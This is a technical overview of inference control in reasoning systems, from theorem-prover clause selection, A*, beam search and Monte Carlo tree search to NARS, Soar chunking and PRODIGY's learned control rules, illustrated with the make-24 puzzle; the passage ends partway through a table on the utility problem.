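# Learned and hard-coded inference control in general-purpose reasoning systems

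## What inference control is

Inference control is the part of a reasoning system that decides which reasoning step to run next, when to abandon an approach, how much effort to give each approach and when to stop. A reasoning step is one unit of work on a problem, such as applying a rule of logic, writing a line of argument or calling a model. Any system that needs more than one step has some inference control, even if it only tries rules in the order a programmer typed them. In hard-coded control, people write the procedure that makes these decisions, and training does not change it. In learned control, the system decides using rules, scores or a neural network produced by training or experience. Many systems combine the two.

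Research on inference control developed around programs that prove theorems, and it now covers language models as well. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) treats test-time compute, the computation a system uses on a problem after training, as a search through "a combinatorial space of partial reasoning states".

### Steps, states and the search space

In one card game, players must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. In this example, the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8. At each step, the player picks two numbers and replaces them with their sum, product, difference (the larger minus the smaller) or quotient, if the division is exact. After three steps one number remains, and the player has succeeded if it is 24.

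A state is everything the solver needs to know to continue. In this game, the state is the list of numbers still in play, which is 4, 7, 8, 8 at the start and 1, 4, 7 after the step 8 ÷ 8 = 1. The search space is the set of all states that the steps can reach. It forms a tree, with the starting numbers at the root and a branch for every possible step.

The tree for four numbers is small. Six pairs and four operations give at most 24 first steps, the three remaining numbers allow at most 12 second steps, and the last two allow 4. That makes at most 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences, which a laptop can run through in well under a second. Starting with six numbers raises the maximum to about 2.76 million. When each small addition to a problem multiplies the possibilities, the growth is called combinatorial explosion, and it can be far worse than in card games. In *Using Neural Networks to Control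 Glut in the Active Logic Machine*, Brody, Austin and colleagues (2021) gave a reasoning program three sentences about a circular library shelf: a certain object is a book, the left-hand neighbour of a book is a book, and the right-hand neighbour of a book is a book. The program can combine rules with each other as well as with facts, so it keeps deriving new general rules. In their runs, the number of new inferences after n rounds seemed to grow like 2^(2^n), which is about 65,000 for four rounds and four billion for five. All of these inferences follow from the premises, but hardly any would help someone find a particular book.

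So something has to choose the next step, and a good step may not look good. If the two eights count as the same, 4, 7, 8, 8 offers 14 different first steps, of which six can still lead to 24. A rule that always takes the result nearest 24 fails here. It starts with 4 × 7 = 28, which leaves 28, 8 and 8, and these cannot make 24. The step 8 ÷ 8 = 1 seems to waste two useful eights, but it leads to the solution (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The rule would also miss the solution 7 × 8 − 4 × 8, even if it were given the first step 4 × 8 = 32, because it would then choose 32 − 8 = 24 and leave the 7 unused.

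### Four decisions

Anyone who writes a program for this game has to decide what to extend, when to go back, how to spread effort and when to stop.

Choosing what to extend means picking a state and a step to try from it. The nearest-to-24 rule does only this, so it doesn't help once the program reaches 28, 8, 8. From there the program can only go back to an earlier state, which it must have stored. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gives an example of such backtracking in Countdown, a larger form of the same game. The numbers are 96, 78, 22 and 11, and the goal is 16. The written trace starts with 96 − 78 = 18, follows several dead ends, returns to the state 11, 22, 18, and then reaches 16 with 22 ÷ 11 = 2 and 18 − 2 = 16.

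A program can work on one line of reasoning at a time or on several, and it can request few or many next steps from each state. In *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026), a language model receives the remaining numbers and proposes up to five next steps. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), the model determines how many to propose.

If the 24 puzzle has a solution, knowing when to stop is easy, because the program can check whether it has reached 24. The numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 have no solution, and a program can only be sure of that after it has ruled out the whole search tree. Knowing when to stop is harder still for most questions people put to a reasoning system, because nothing marks the right answer as right. The system has to judge whether another step is worth the computation.

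These choices make up the meta level of a system, while the arithmetic or logic itself happens at the object level. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning by these choices in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. They count a process as search only if both the next step and the stopping time depend on what the process has found so far. A recipe that always runs the same five operations in the same order makes no such choices.

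### Logic and control

Researchers in automated deduction early on separated the choice of inference steps from the reasoning itself. Eisinger and Ohlbach (1990), in *Deduction Systems Based on Resolution*, divide a deduction system into four layers. The logic defines which statements follow from which. The calculus provides rules for deriving formulas by manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning. The state transition system represents the formulas, and the changes the rules make to them, in the computer. The control layer selects the most promising of the applicable steps. They add that traditional logicians had contributed little on representation or control.

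The best-known version of the idea, though a coarser one, is the equation Algorithm = Logic + Control by Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming. The logic is the knowledge about a problem, and the control is the strategy for using it. In *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, Kowalski (1988) recalls that his Edinburgh colleague Pat Hayes had already been arguing that "computation is controlled deduction", and that Hayes complained that Kowalski seemed to be taking the credit. The two men also wanted different things from separating logic and control. Hayes proposed to leave the logical description of a problem alone and vary the control until the program ran efficiently. In Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed in 1972, the control is fixed, and a programmer who wants better behaviour rewrites the logic.

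Kowalski claimed that the logic determines what an algorithm means and the control affects only its efficiency. He is right about make 24, because every step in the game is sound. A system is sound if it derives only what follows from its premises, as when 8 ÷ 8 gives 1. Control therefore affects only the order in which the program derives true statements. A program that chose its steps at random might take a long time, but if it reached 24 using every number, its solution would be correct.

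Control that affects "only efficiency" can still delay an answer indefinitely, which is not much different from having no answer. A system is complete if it eventually finds a solution whenever one exists, and bad control can destroy completeness without affecting soundness. The nearest-to-24 rule does this if the program never backtracks. Prolog is incomplete because it follows one branch to the end before trying the next, and some branches never end. Kowalski admits that he found this hard to accept at the time.

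The system that Brody and colleagues built lets its users choose how much completeness to give up to avoid useless conclusions. A network gives each potential inference a priority, and the system drops those beyond a threshold and runs only the best few at each step. The remaining inferences are as sound as before, but the system may drop one that mattered. If users open the threshold fully and have the system process the entire queue at every step, they restore completeness, but the system again draws a large number of useless conclusions.

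Inefficiency also turned many people against the general-purpose approach. In the late 1960s Cordell Green showed how to express question-answering, planning and program-writing in logic, but the provers available to him were, in Kowalski's words, "intolerably redundant, combinatorially explosive, and unnatural in behavior". Hand-written procedures for particular domains became fashionable in North America. An alternative was to keep the general prover and give it advice, in sentences, about what to do next. John McCarthy observed in his note *How to control reasoning* (1985) that people had been proposing this since the early 1970s, perhaps earlier, but nobody had worked out what the sentences should look like or how a prover should use them.

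### When a step can be wrong

Kowalski's claim requires sound inference steps, which language models do not provide. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of a text. When it works on a problem, it can write a chain of thought, the intermediate text leading to an answer. A single pass through the network has a fixed depth, but, as Nwadike and colleagues explain, the model can take more steps on a harder problem by writing down partial results and reading them back.

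A model may get any of those steps wrong by making an arithmetic error or losing track of a number. People make these mistakes too. In *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search*, three of the ten sample steps that show the model how to play the game leave the new number off the list. One lists only 4 and 8 as the remaining numbers after 4 × 6 = 24, omitting the 24, so a solver that continued from there would be working on a different puzzle.

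A model that follows a single chain of thought can correct an early mistake later in the same text, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this self-revision as the way such a system recovers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls a single chain fragile because later steps build on an early mistake "with no mechanism for recovery". Whether the model corrects itself depends on control, and so does whether the final answer is right.

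Pruning, for example, means discarding a state for good. Hariri and colleagues call a check sound for rejection if a "no" implies that every possible continuation fails, and pruning is safe only with such a check. Working through all the continuations of 28, 8, 8 meets this standard, but a model's guess that 1, 4, 7 looks hopeless does not, and a system that acts on the guess may return a wrong answer from another branch. Extra computation can also make answers worse, which could not happen if every step were sound. Hariri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a system sampled many answers from a model and kept the one that a learned evaluator scored highest. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell, because picking the top score exploits the evaluator's mistakes.

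Expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules, faced this problem much earlier. Cohen's *The control of reasoning under uncertainty* uses medical diagnosis as its example. A program that cannot easily change focus may keep pursuing the wrong disease, and one that draws too few inferences may misdiagnose. Too many tests can harm the patient.

Good control can also rescue unreliable steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a fairly small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes a little over a million moves, and they allowed no mistakes. Their harness, meaning the ordinary program around a model that calls it and passes it context, asked for one move per call. It threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted, and it kept sampling until one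 answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability p, errors are independent and all wrong answers happen to agree (the worst case), the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If p is 0.999, the chance of finishing a million moves without error is almost zero with k = 1, which means no voting. It rises to about 35% with k = 2 and about 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues ran the system with k = 3 and it made no errors. The calculation keeps the model and its instructions fixed and changes only the rule for how much effort to use and when to stop, yet the outcome goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. This requires the right answer to be likelier than any wrong one. In the experiment, the prompt also spelled out the overall strategy, and errors were not perfectly independent, as one step took 18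 rounds.

### From fixed to learned control

Much of the learned control in this field comes from reinforcement learning, which lets a system act, scores the outcome and makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. The result may be a policy, a learned rule for choosing the next action, or a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given state. In make 24, a good policy given 4, 7, 8, 8 might choose 8 ÷ 8, which leaves 1, 4, 7. A good value function would rate 1, 4, 7 above 28, 8, 8.

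Some designs use neither, and a fixed algorithm makes every control decision. Examples include Prolog and a program that tries the steps in a set order and backs up at dead ends. The voting loop of Meyerson and colleagues is also an example, even though a trained model supplies the moves.

Other designs put learned scores inside a hand-written search loop, which repeatedly chooses a partial solution, extends it and stores the results. The inference queue of Brody and colleagues works this way. In one of their tests, the premises supported 100 conclusions. The system drew fewer than 50 of them with random priorities and more than 90 with trained priorities. The scoring network could only reorder or drop inferences, so a bad score could make the system miss a conclusion but not draw a false one.

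A learned program can also do the choosing while people set the limits. A language model that writes "28, 8, 8 doesn't work, try something else" has backtracked without direction from an outside search algorithm. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, describes reinforcement learning as the way models learn to search, allocate compute and verify their work as they go. The harness can still cap the length of the text or stop the model.

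Real systems can combine hard-coded and learned control. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, a hand-written algorithm runs the search, but a language model generates the steps, determines how many to generate and estimates how promising each state is. This combination reached 81% accuracy on the game of 24. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* comes closer to what Hayes had in mind, because the methods it compares use the same prompts to generate steps and differ only in their selection rule. Keeping the steps constant is harder when comparing trained reasoning models. Hariri and colleagues warn that two such models may differ simultaneously in their training, reasoning style, budget and method of combining answers.

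## Fixed control algorithms and what they guarantee

Once a property of a hand-written controller has been proved, it holds for every problem that meets the proof's conditions. Typically, the proof shows that the controller is complete or that the solution it finds is optimal. Proofs rarely give a useful limit on how long the controller takes.

### The given-clause loop

The leading provers for first-order logic, such as E and Vampire, search for a contradiction. They rewrite the axioms and the negation of the target statement as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The empty clause has no alternatives, so it can never hold. If the prover derives it, the target statement must follow from the axioms.

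The given-clause loop divides clauses into a processed set and an unprocessed set. The prover has already combined the processed clauses with each other in every way the rules allow. In each round, it picks one unprocessed clause (the given clause), draws every possible inference from it and the processed clauses, and adds the conclusions to the unprocessed set. It then moves the given clause to the processed set.

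A prover's success depends heavily on which clause it selects next. A perfect selector would choose only clauses that end up in the proof, but Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, points out that it must be intractable to compute, because it would essentially remove the search from theorem proving. Provers instead use a clause's weight (roughly its number of symbols) and its age, which are both quick to compute. They also ignore nearly everything that has happened in the search so far. Suda suspects this is for efficiency, since a prover whose preferences kept changing could not quickly keep its waiting clauses in order.

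The baseline for E in Schulz (2026), *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness*, repeatedly picks the lightest clause ten times and then the oldest clause once. Preferring light clauses makes sense because the empty clause has no symbols. But if new light clauses keep arriving, a prover that selects only by weight may never process a heavy clause that the proof may need. Picking the oldest clause at regular intervals prevents this. If 100 waiting clauses are older than the heavy one, the prover reaches it after at most 101 age picks, or 1,111 picks in total, because later arrivals can't get ahead of it in order of age.

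A selection rule is fair if it never delays a non-redundant clause forever. If the selection is fair and the inference rules are complete, the prover eventually derives the empty clause whenever the target statement follows from the axioms. Schulz notes that selecting by weight alone can be fair, provided that the prover removes clauses that others make superfluous and only finitely many different clauses fall below any given weight.

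A prover that is guaranteed to find a proof eventually often takes too long in practice. Schulz ran the baseline on 19,351 problems from TPTP, the standard library for testing provers, and it settled 8,600 of them within a limit of 60 seconds of processor time each. It found a proof for 7,627 and ran out of new inferences for the other 973, which shows that no proof exists for those. Schulz then changed the weight measure so that any variable-free term from the target statement counts as a single symbol, and E settled 9,010. Both versions are fair and have the same guarantee, so the guarantee cannot explain the 410 extra problems. Eight variants together settled 10,216, so no single order was best for every problem.

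### A* and the cheapest solution

The given-clause loop accepts any proof. A* is for problems in which each step has a cost and the user wants the cheapest solution, such as the shortest road route between two cities. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it. The algorithm stores every state it has found, with the cheapest known path to each, and marks it as open if it still has to extend it. It always extends the open state n with the lowest value of

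f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to a goal. A* stops when it selects a goal state for extension, which may be some time after it first came across that state.

The answer is optimal if h never overestimates the true remaining cost. On a road map, the straight-line distance meets this condition because no road can be shorter. To see why this is enough, suppose the lowest-cost route costs 10 and A* has so far reached the goal only by a route that costs 12. Some state on the lowest-cost route must still be open, with the correct value of g. Its h is no more than the true remaining cost, so its f is at most 10, and A* will extend that state before selecting the goal at 12. Hart and colleagues also require every step to cost at least some fixed positive amount, because otherwise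 the search could follow an endless path of steps with ever smaller costs.

A stronger condition, consistency, requires that f never decrease along a path. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) applies A* to logical proofs and gives the corresponding result: with a consistent estimate, A* selects no more items than any other algorithm with the same information.

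Even a search that examines as few states as possible can have far too many to examine. Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022) explain in *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* that, to prove a solution optimal, a search must examine every reachable state whose f is below that solution's cost. A better estimate may not help much. Helmert and Röger proved in *How Good Is Almost Perfect?* that on several common planning problems A* must explore exponentially many states even if its estimate is never off by more than a small constant. Specialised methods can solve some of these problems easily.

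One remedy is to accept a slightly worse solution. Weighted A* multiplies h by a number w, which makes the search favour states that seem close to a goal, and guarantees a solution cost of at most w times the optimum. With w = 1.5, the cost may be up to 50% above the optimum. Fickert and colleagues compared several algorithms with this kind of guarantee, including some that estimate which extension will be most useful. The algorithm that did best on most benchmarks alternates between three queues, each ordered differently. Theorem provers alternate between weight and age for a similar reason, which is that no single measure is reliable enough on its own.

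### Two searches for 24

An optimality guarantee can mean little. In the puzzle 4, 7, 8, 8, every solution takes three steps, so every solution is optimal. The choice of h affects only the speed of the search.

Suppose h is always 0, which never overestimates. A finished solution has f = 3 and every unfinished state has a lower f, so A* must extend all the unfinished states before it accepts an answer. If it merges identical states, it tries 14 first steps, 136 second steps and 236 third steps, or 386 in total.

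A better estimate is the number of steps left, which is always one less than the count of numbers in play. With this estimate, f is 3 for every state, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines the search order. In this example, A* prefers states with fewer numbers left, then those whose newest number is closest to 24, then those whose newest number is larger. It tries the 14 first steps, then spends 31 steps exploring every continuation of 28, 8, 8 without success. It moves to 32, 7, 8 and finds 7 × 8 − 4 × 8 after another 35 steps. The total is 80 steps, about a fifth of the first count, and both versions of A* have the same guarantee.

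Beam search limits memory by storing only the k best states at each depth and deleting the rest. The number k is the beam width. With a width of 3 and the same preference for numbers close to 24, beam search tries the 14 possible first steps and keeps the states that contain 28, 32 and 16. These allow 27 second steps, of which the best three produce 24, 25 and 23. None of the remaining 9 steps reaches a solution, so the search fails after 50 steps. Beam search kept the solvable state 32, 7, 8, but it deleted the next state on the path to the solution because 7 × 8 = 56 is too far from 24.

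Beam search guarantees a limit on computation because it extends at most k states at each depth. If the depth is known, the user can calculate the maximum in advance. A beam wide enough to hold every state would make the search complete, but it would not reduce the computation.

### Tree of Thoughts

Tree of Thoughts puts a language model inside this sort of search. A thought is a piece of text that takes the problem one step further, such as "8 ÷ 8 = 1, leaving 1, 4, 7". The harness stores the partial solutions as a tree. It prompts the model to propose several next thoughts and then to evaluate them, and uses the evaluations to decide which to keep. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025), this adds looking ahead, pruning weak branches and backtracking to a single chain of thought. If the harness keeps the k best thoughts at each depth, the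 method is beam search with the model supplying both the steps and the scores.

The limit on the number of model calls carries over from beam search, but a wide enough beam no longer guarantees completeness. An ordinary program can list all 14 first steps in make 24, whereas a model may never propose the one a solution needs, and no search rule can select a step that isn't in the tree. The model's steps and ratings can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an extension in which several model agents build trees in parallel, a validator checks each thought for logic, factual accuracy and completeness, and the agents vote on the answer, repeating the process if they don't agree. This may catch more mistakes, but the validator is fallible too, so it doesn't restore the guarantee.

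### Monte Carlo tree search

A* relies on its estimate from the start, whereas Monte Carlo tree search treats estimates as noisy and improves them by returning to promising parts of the tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each round, called a simulation, into four phases. In selection, the program walks down from the root, choosing an action at each state until it reaches a state not yet in the tree. In expansion, it adds that state to the tree. In evaluation, it estimates how good the state is. In backup, it uses the estimate to update the average for every action on the path back to the root.

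Many programs select actions with a formula called PUCT. At state s, they choose the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found so far after taking action a in state s. N(s,a) is how many times the search has taken a in s, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total over all actions b available in s. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability a policy gives a before the search begins. The constant c sets the weight of exploration against Q. The second term is thus a bonus for actions that have a high prior but that the search has seldom tried.

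For example, suppose c is 1.25 and the search has tried 4 × 7 fifteen times and 8 ÷ 8 once. Their priors are 0.7 and 0.3, and their average values are 0.2 and 0.1. The total count is 16, and its square root is 4. The score of 4 × 7 is 0.2 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 4/16, or about 0.42. The score of 8 ÷ 8 is 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.85, so the search tries 8 ÷ 8 next, despite its lower prior and average.

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, increases c slowly as visits accumulate. The version in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) replaces c with c₁ + log((Σ_b N(s,b) + c₂ + 1)/c₂). With the published settings of 1.25 for c₁ and 19,652 for c₂, this value starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.94 after 19,652 visits.

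An older formula, UCT, has no prior and uses the bonus c · √(log N/(1 + n)), where N is the total number of visits to the state and n the number for the action. The bonus of a neglected action keeps growing, so the search always returns to it, and its choices converge to the best ones as the number of visits grows. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, reports that nobody has fully derived PUCT from such principles, and that people generally assume its designers found it by experiment. After PUCT was introduced, other work justified its form by showing that it tracks the solution of an optimisation problem that balances high value against staying close to the prior.

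The MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), describes its search as based on an approach that converges to the optimal policy. That is a fair description of the earlier method, but the guarantee can fail under MuZero's formula for selecting actions, because an action with a prior of zero gets no exploration bonus however long the search runs.

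Even guaranteed convergence can take impractically long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which every state offers two actions, one that leaves the best path for a fixed reward and one that continues along it. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, where D is the depth of the tree, and each later exit gives less. Only following the path to the end gives the full reward of 1. The best path therefore looks worse and worse until the last step, and the search keeps going back to the early exits. At a depth of 20, it needs at least 10^156837 rounds to find the best leaf, even with a bonus that explores more than the usual logarithmic one. With the logarithmic bonus, the result is worse still. The tree has only about a million leaves, so trying each of them once would take about a million rounds.

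Coquelin and Munos also give a safe version with much larger bonuses near the root. It avoids the failure, but it samples both root actions almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with the tree's depth, even if one action is plainly useless. Their tree is a worst case, and programs built on Monte Carlo tree search have beaten the best human players at Go. But those successes depended on good priors and value estimates, which the convergence theorem doesn't provide.

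### Levin's universal search

All of these controllers search among the steps of a particular problem, while Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, searches among programs. It works for any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a brief guide to the field, starts with the simple case of two algorithms that might solve a problem, when nobody knows which is faster. A computer can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time the faster one would take alone.

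Levin extended this to all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the time. A program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l), which means that each extra bit halves its share. The search checks whatever the programs output and stops at the first correct answer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the total time as

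2^l × (t + v)

where l is the length of any program that solves the problem, t is its running time and v is the time needed to check its answer. The user doesn't have to know which program this is.

The factor 2^l depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so in theory universal search is as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. In practice, that constant makes the search too slow for all but very short programs. Suppose a 20-bit program finds and checks the answer in 1,000 steps. The bound is 2^20 × 1,000, or about a billion steps. A modern computer could manage that, but 20 bits is only two and a half characters of ordinary text. For a 60-bit program with the same running time, the bound is about 10^21 steps, which would take over 36,000 years at a billion steps a second. The choice of programming language also matters because, as *How do humans succeed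 in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) points out, every redundant bit it requires doubles the time.

Hutter found a way to remove the large multiplier. His algorithm spends 10% of its time looking for programs that provably solve the problem, 10% computing how long they would take, and 80% running the one that currently has the best time bound. Apart from the time spent computing these bounds and a fixed overhead, the algorithm takes at most five times the proven bound of any such program. However, the estimated overhead contains 2 raised to the length of the proof in bits, which is more than 10^300 steps for a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text. Hutter himself calls these constants "tremendous". He also notes that people have applied Levin search successfully "when handled with care", so the idea of giving short programs more time may be more useful than the theorem.

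### NARS: giving up exhaustive search

Some designers do not promise an eventual answer. NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is a general-purpose reasoner that Pei Wang has developed since the 1990s. Wang (2021) explains in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* that he designed it for conditions in which knowledge and resources are insufficient. Its problems are often new, so it has no ready-made procedure for solving them. More problems, some of them urgent, may arrive at any moment, and there is never enough time to explore every path. A guarantee about what happens after unlimited search is of little use under these assumptions.

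NARS stores its knowledge as a network of concepts, each with its own beliefs and tasks, where a task may be a question, a goal or a new piece of information. In every cycle it selects a concept, then a task and a belief within it, and applies whichever inference rules fit the pair. The conclusions become new tasks. NARS is more likely to select items with higher priority, and it adjusts the priorities according to its experience and the current situation. The cycle never changes, but two copies with different histories may take different steps on the same question, and even one copy may give a different answer when asked again. Tasks have no preset end point, and the system runs until someone stops it.

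Hammer and Lofthouse's *'OpenNARS for Applications'* describes a version of NARS for practical use. The system keeps current items, called events, in a fixed-size queue and drops the lowest-priority event when the queue is full. In each cycle, it takes the highest-priority events, combines them with related concepts, and puts the results and the original events back with lower priorities. A new conclusion's priority depends on the event that led to it, the strength of its evidence, the priority of the concept involved and the conclusion's complexity. For a conclusion with c parts, the complexity factor is 1/log₂(1 + c), which is 1 for a single part and 1/3 for seven.

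This preference for simple conclusions resembles a theorem prover's preference for light clauses. In the given-clause loop, however, a clause that waits long enough becomes the oldest and is selected. OpenNARS for Applications is deliberately unfair. An event loses priority while it waits and may drop out of the queue, so a conclusion may be gone by the time a later problem needs it.

In exchange, the designers can make guarantees that a complete prover can't: memory stays within a fixed limit, and each cycle takes roughly constant time. If no new input arrives, all priorities decay towards zero, so old tasks can't keep the system from responding to something new. In one test, a vision network passed descriptions of drawn shapes to the reasoner, which then had to answer questions such as what was to the left of the unfilled circle. After 20 example inputs, it answered correctly within 50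 inference steps 80% of the time. The test was small and the task simple, and a conventional database could answer such questions perfectly once it had the positions. The case for NARS rests on situations where nobody knows in advance which questions will come or how much time there will be.

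## Control rules learned by symbolic reasoners

NARS changes its priorities with experience, but each priority is a number attached to one concept or task. A control rule is more general: it specifies when a step is worth taking or avoiding, so a system can apply it to new problems. People first wrote such rules by hand. During the 1980s, several systems began to learn them from their own attempts to solve problems.

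### Davis's meta-rules

Work on expert systems had already produced a partial answer when McCarthy remarked in 1985 that nobody had worked out what advice to a reasoner should look like. Davis's *Meta-Rules* (1980) addresses what he calls saturation, where so many rules bear on a goal that trying them all is unrealistic. Davis adds a second set of rules about which ordinary rules to use. He developed them for MYCIN, a medical expert system, but explains them with an imaginary investment adviser of the same design.

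One of the adviser's ordinary rules recommends shares in Pacific Gas and Electric if the investment is long-term, the risk should be low and the economy is heading for a recession. Finding out whether a recession is coming may take a lot of computation. A meta-rule therefore marks rules that mention a coming recession as probably not useful if the leading economic indicators have been climbing steadily for several months. To choose a stock, the system collects every rule that could recommend one, runs the meta-rules for that goal, and sorts the list by the meta-rules' conclusions before it tries any of the ordinary rules. If the indicators have been climbing, the recession rule moves towards the end of the list. The system deletes a rule from the list only if a meta-rule concludes with certainty that it is useless.

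Davis distinguishes a rule that is unlikely to help from one that is wrong. A programmer could have added "the indicators have not been climbing" to the conditions of the Pacific Gas and Electric rule, but then the rule could never apply while the indicators were rising, even if a recession was coming. Similarly, a child with sudden abdominal pain might have porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children, and a doctor would test for it last without ruling it out.

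To find the rules that the meta-rule affects, the program reads the code of the ordinary rules and picks out those that mention a recession. The meta-rule doesn't list them by name, so it will also cover any such rule added later. Meta-rules have the same format as ordinary rules and run on the same inference engine, so people can read them as easily as the program can. The design also allows meta-rules about meta-rules, although Davis found no examples that needed them.

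He had little evidence that any of this was useful. He admits that the mechanism had "somewhat the character of a solution looking for a problem", since he and his colleagues wrote about a dozen meta-rules and MYCIN was still small enough to try all its ordinary rules.

### Chunking in Soar

Soar, a general problem-solving system, writes its own rules. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991) describe its two-phase cycle in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*. First, every stored rule whose conditions match the current situation adds its conclusion to a working memory. Some conclusions are preferences, such as "this action is better than that one". A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to choose an action. If they don't settle the choice, Soar has reached an impasse and sets a subgoal to resolve it. When several actions tie, Soar normally tries them out by looking ahead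 and turns the results into new preferences.

Once Soar has resolved the impasse, it stores a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's action is the result of the subgoal. To find the conditions, Soar traces back through the rules that ran in the subgoal to the facts about the original situation that the result depended on. It leaves out everything else, which makes the chunk more general than the case it came from. For instance, if a choice about the units column of a subtraction did not depend on the hundreds column, the chunk won't mention the hundreds column.

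Rosenbloom and colleagues use subtraction as an example. In one version, Soar has nine elementary operations, such as writing a digit, moving one column to the left or adding ten to the top digit, and it considers all of them at every point. To subtract 3 from 22, it at first has to search repeatedly for the right operation. After learning, it makes each choice directly. It tries to write the difference in the units column, can't because 2 is less than 3, borrows from the tens, and finishes the problem. Soar has learned the order of the steps, which its programmers had written into an earlier version.

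Chunks, the rules Soar learns, save it from repeating a search. But Tambe and Rosenbloom point out in *On the Masking Effect* that when learned rules supply a solution, the system may miss a better one that the original search would have produced.

### A rule derived from a trace

PRODIGY, a planner built at Carnegie Mellon University, proves that a control rule is justified before storing it. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Steven Minton's 1988 book on the system lists four decisions that PRODIGY makes: which state to extend, which goal to pursue, which action to use to achieve it, and which objects to use in the action. For each decision, a control rule can select an option, reject it or give it preference over another.

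*Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) gives an example from a machine shop. If two parts both need a hole and one of them is already in the drill press, PRODIGY should work on that one first. It could derive this rule from a single trace. Suppose part 1 is in the press, the right drill bit is fitted, and both parts are ready for drilling, but the planner starts with part 2. It removes part 1, inserts part 2, drills it, removes it, puts part 1 back and drills that. This takes six actions, whereas starting with part 1 would have taken four. The trace shows that the planner's first choice undid a condition it needed later, that part 1 was in the press.

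The learner then uses the definitions of the actions to explain why this happened. A part must be in the press before the machine can drill it, and the press must be empty before a part can go in. So whenever one part is in the press, drilling another means taking the first one out. This proof does not depend on which two parts they were, what they were made of or which bit was in the drill, so the learner can replace the parts with variables A and B and drop the other details. Under the resulting rule, the system prefers the goal for A when A and B both need holes and A is in the press.

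Minton called his version of this method explanation-based specialisation; the general name is explanation-based learning. It can learn a rule from one example because the proof supports the rule. However, the system needs a complete and correct description of its domain, which is available for a toy machine shop but seldom for anything messier. Everything the method learns also already followed from what the system knew. The lecture notes *Explanation-Based Learning* describe this as learning to solve problems faster, rather than learning to solve previously insoluble ones, but also raise the objection that under a time limit the two can amount to the same thing.

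Minton and Carbonell's *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* describes how PRODIGY learns control rules from solutions, failures and goals that interfere with each other, as in the drilling example. According to Zito-Wolf, most of the useful rules came from failures and interference. Preference rules only change the order of the search, whereas select and reject rules remove branches. Veloso and colleagues warn that careless use of select and reject rules can prune the solution and make the planner incomplete.

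### The utility problem

Minton and others noticed that a system like PRODIGY could get slower after learning. Francis and Ram explain in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* that this happens because the planner has to match all its control rules against the situation at every state in the search to see which ones apply. This matching takes time even when no rule applies.

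Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required the total benefit of applying a piece of control knowledge to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton's formula for a single rule is

utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average matching cost

The frequency is the fraction of tests in which the rule applies. Suppose a rule applies in one test out of 100 and saves 50 milliseconds of search each time it applies. Its average saving is 0.5 milliseconds per test. If each test takes 0.2 milliseconds, the planner saves a net average of 0.3 milliseconds per test. If each test takes 0.8 milliseconds, the planner loses an average of 0.3 milliseconds per test, even though the rule's advice is right every time it applies.

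The same arithmetic limits the size of the whole rule set. Suppose a planner without control rules examines 1,000 states at 10 milliseconds each, which takes 10 seconds. With rules it examines only 100 states, but it must test every rule at each one, at 0.1 milliseconds per rule.

| Number of rules | Time per state | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 ms | 10 s |
| 300 | 40 ms | 4 s |
| 900 | 100 ms | 10 s |
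| 2,000 | 210 ms | 21 s |

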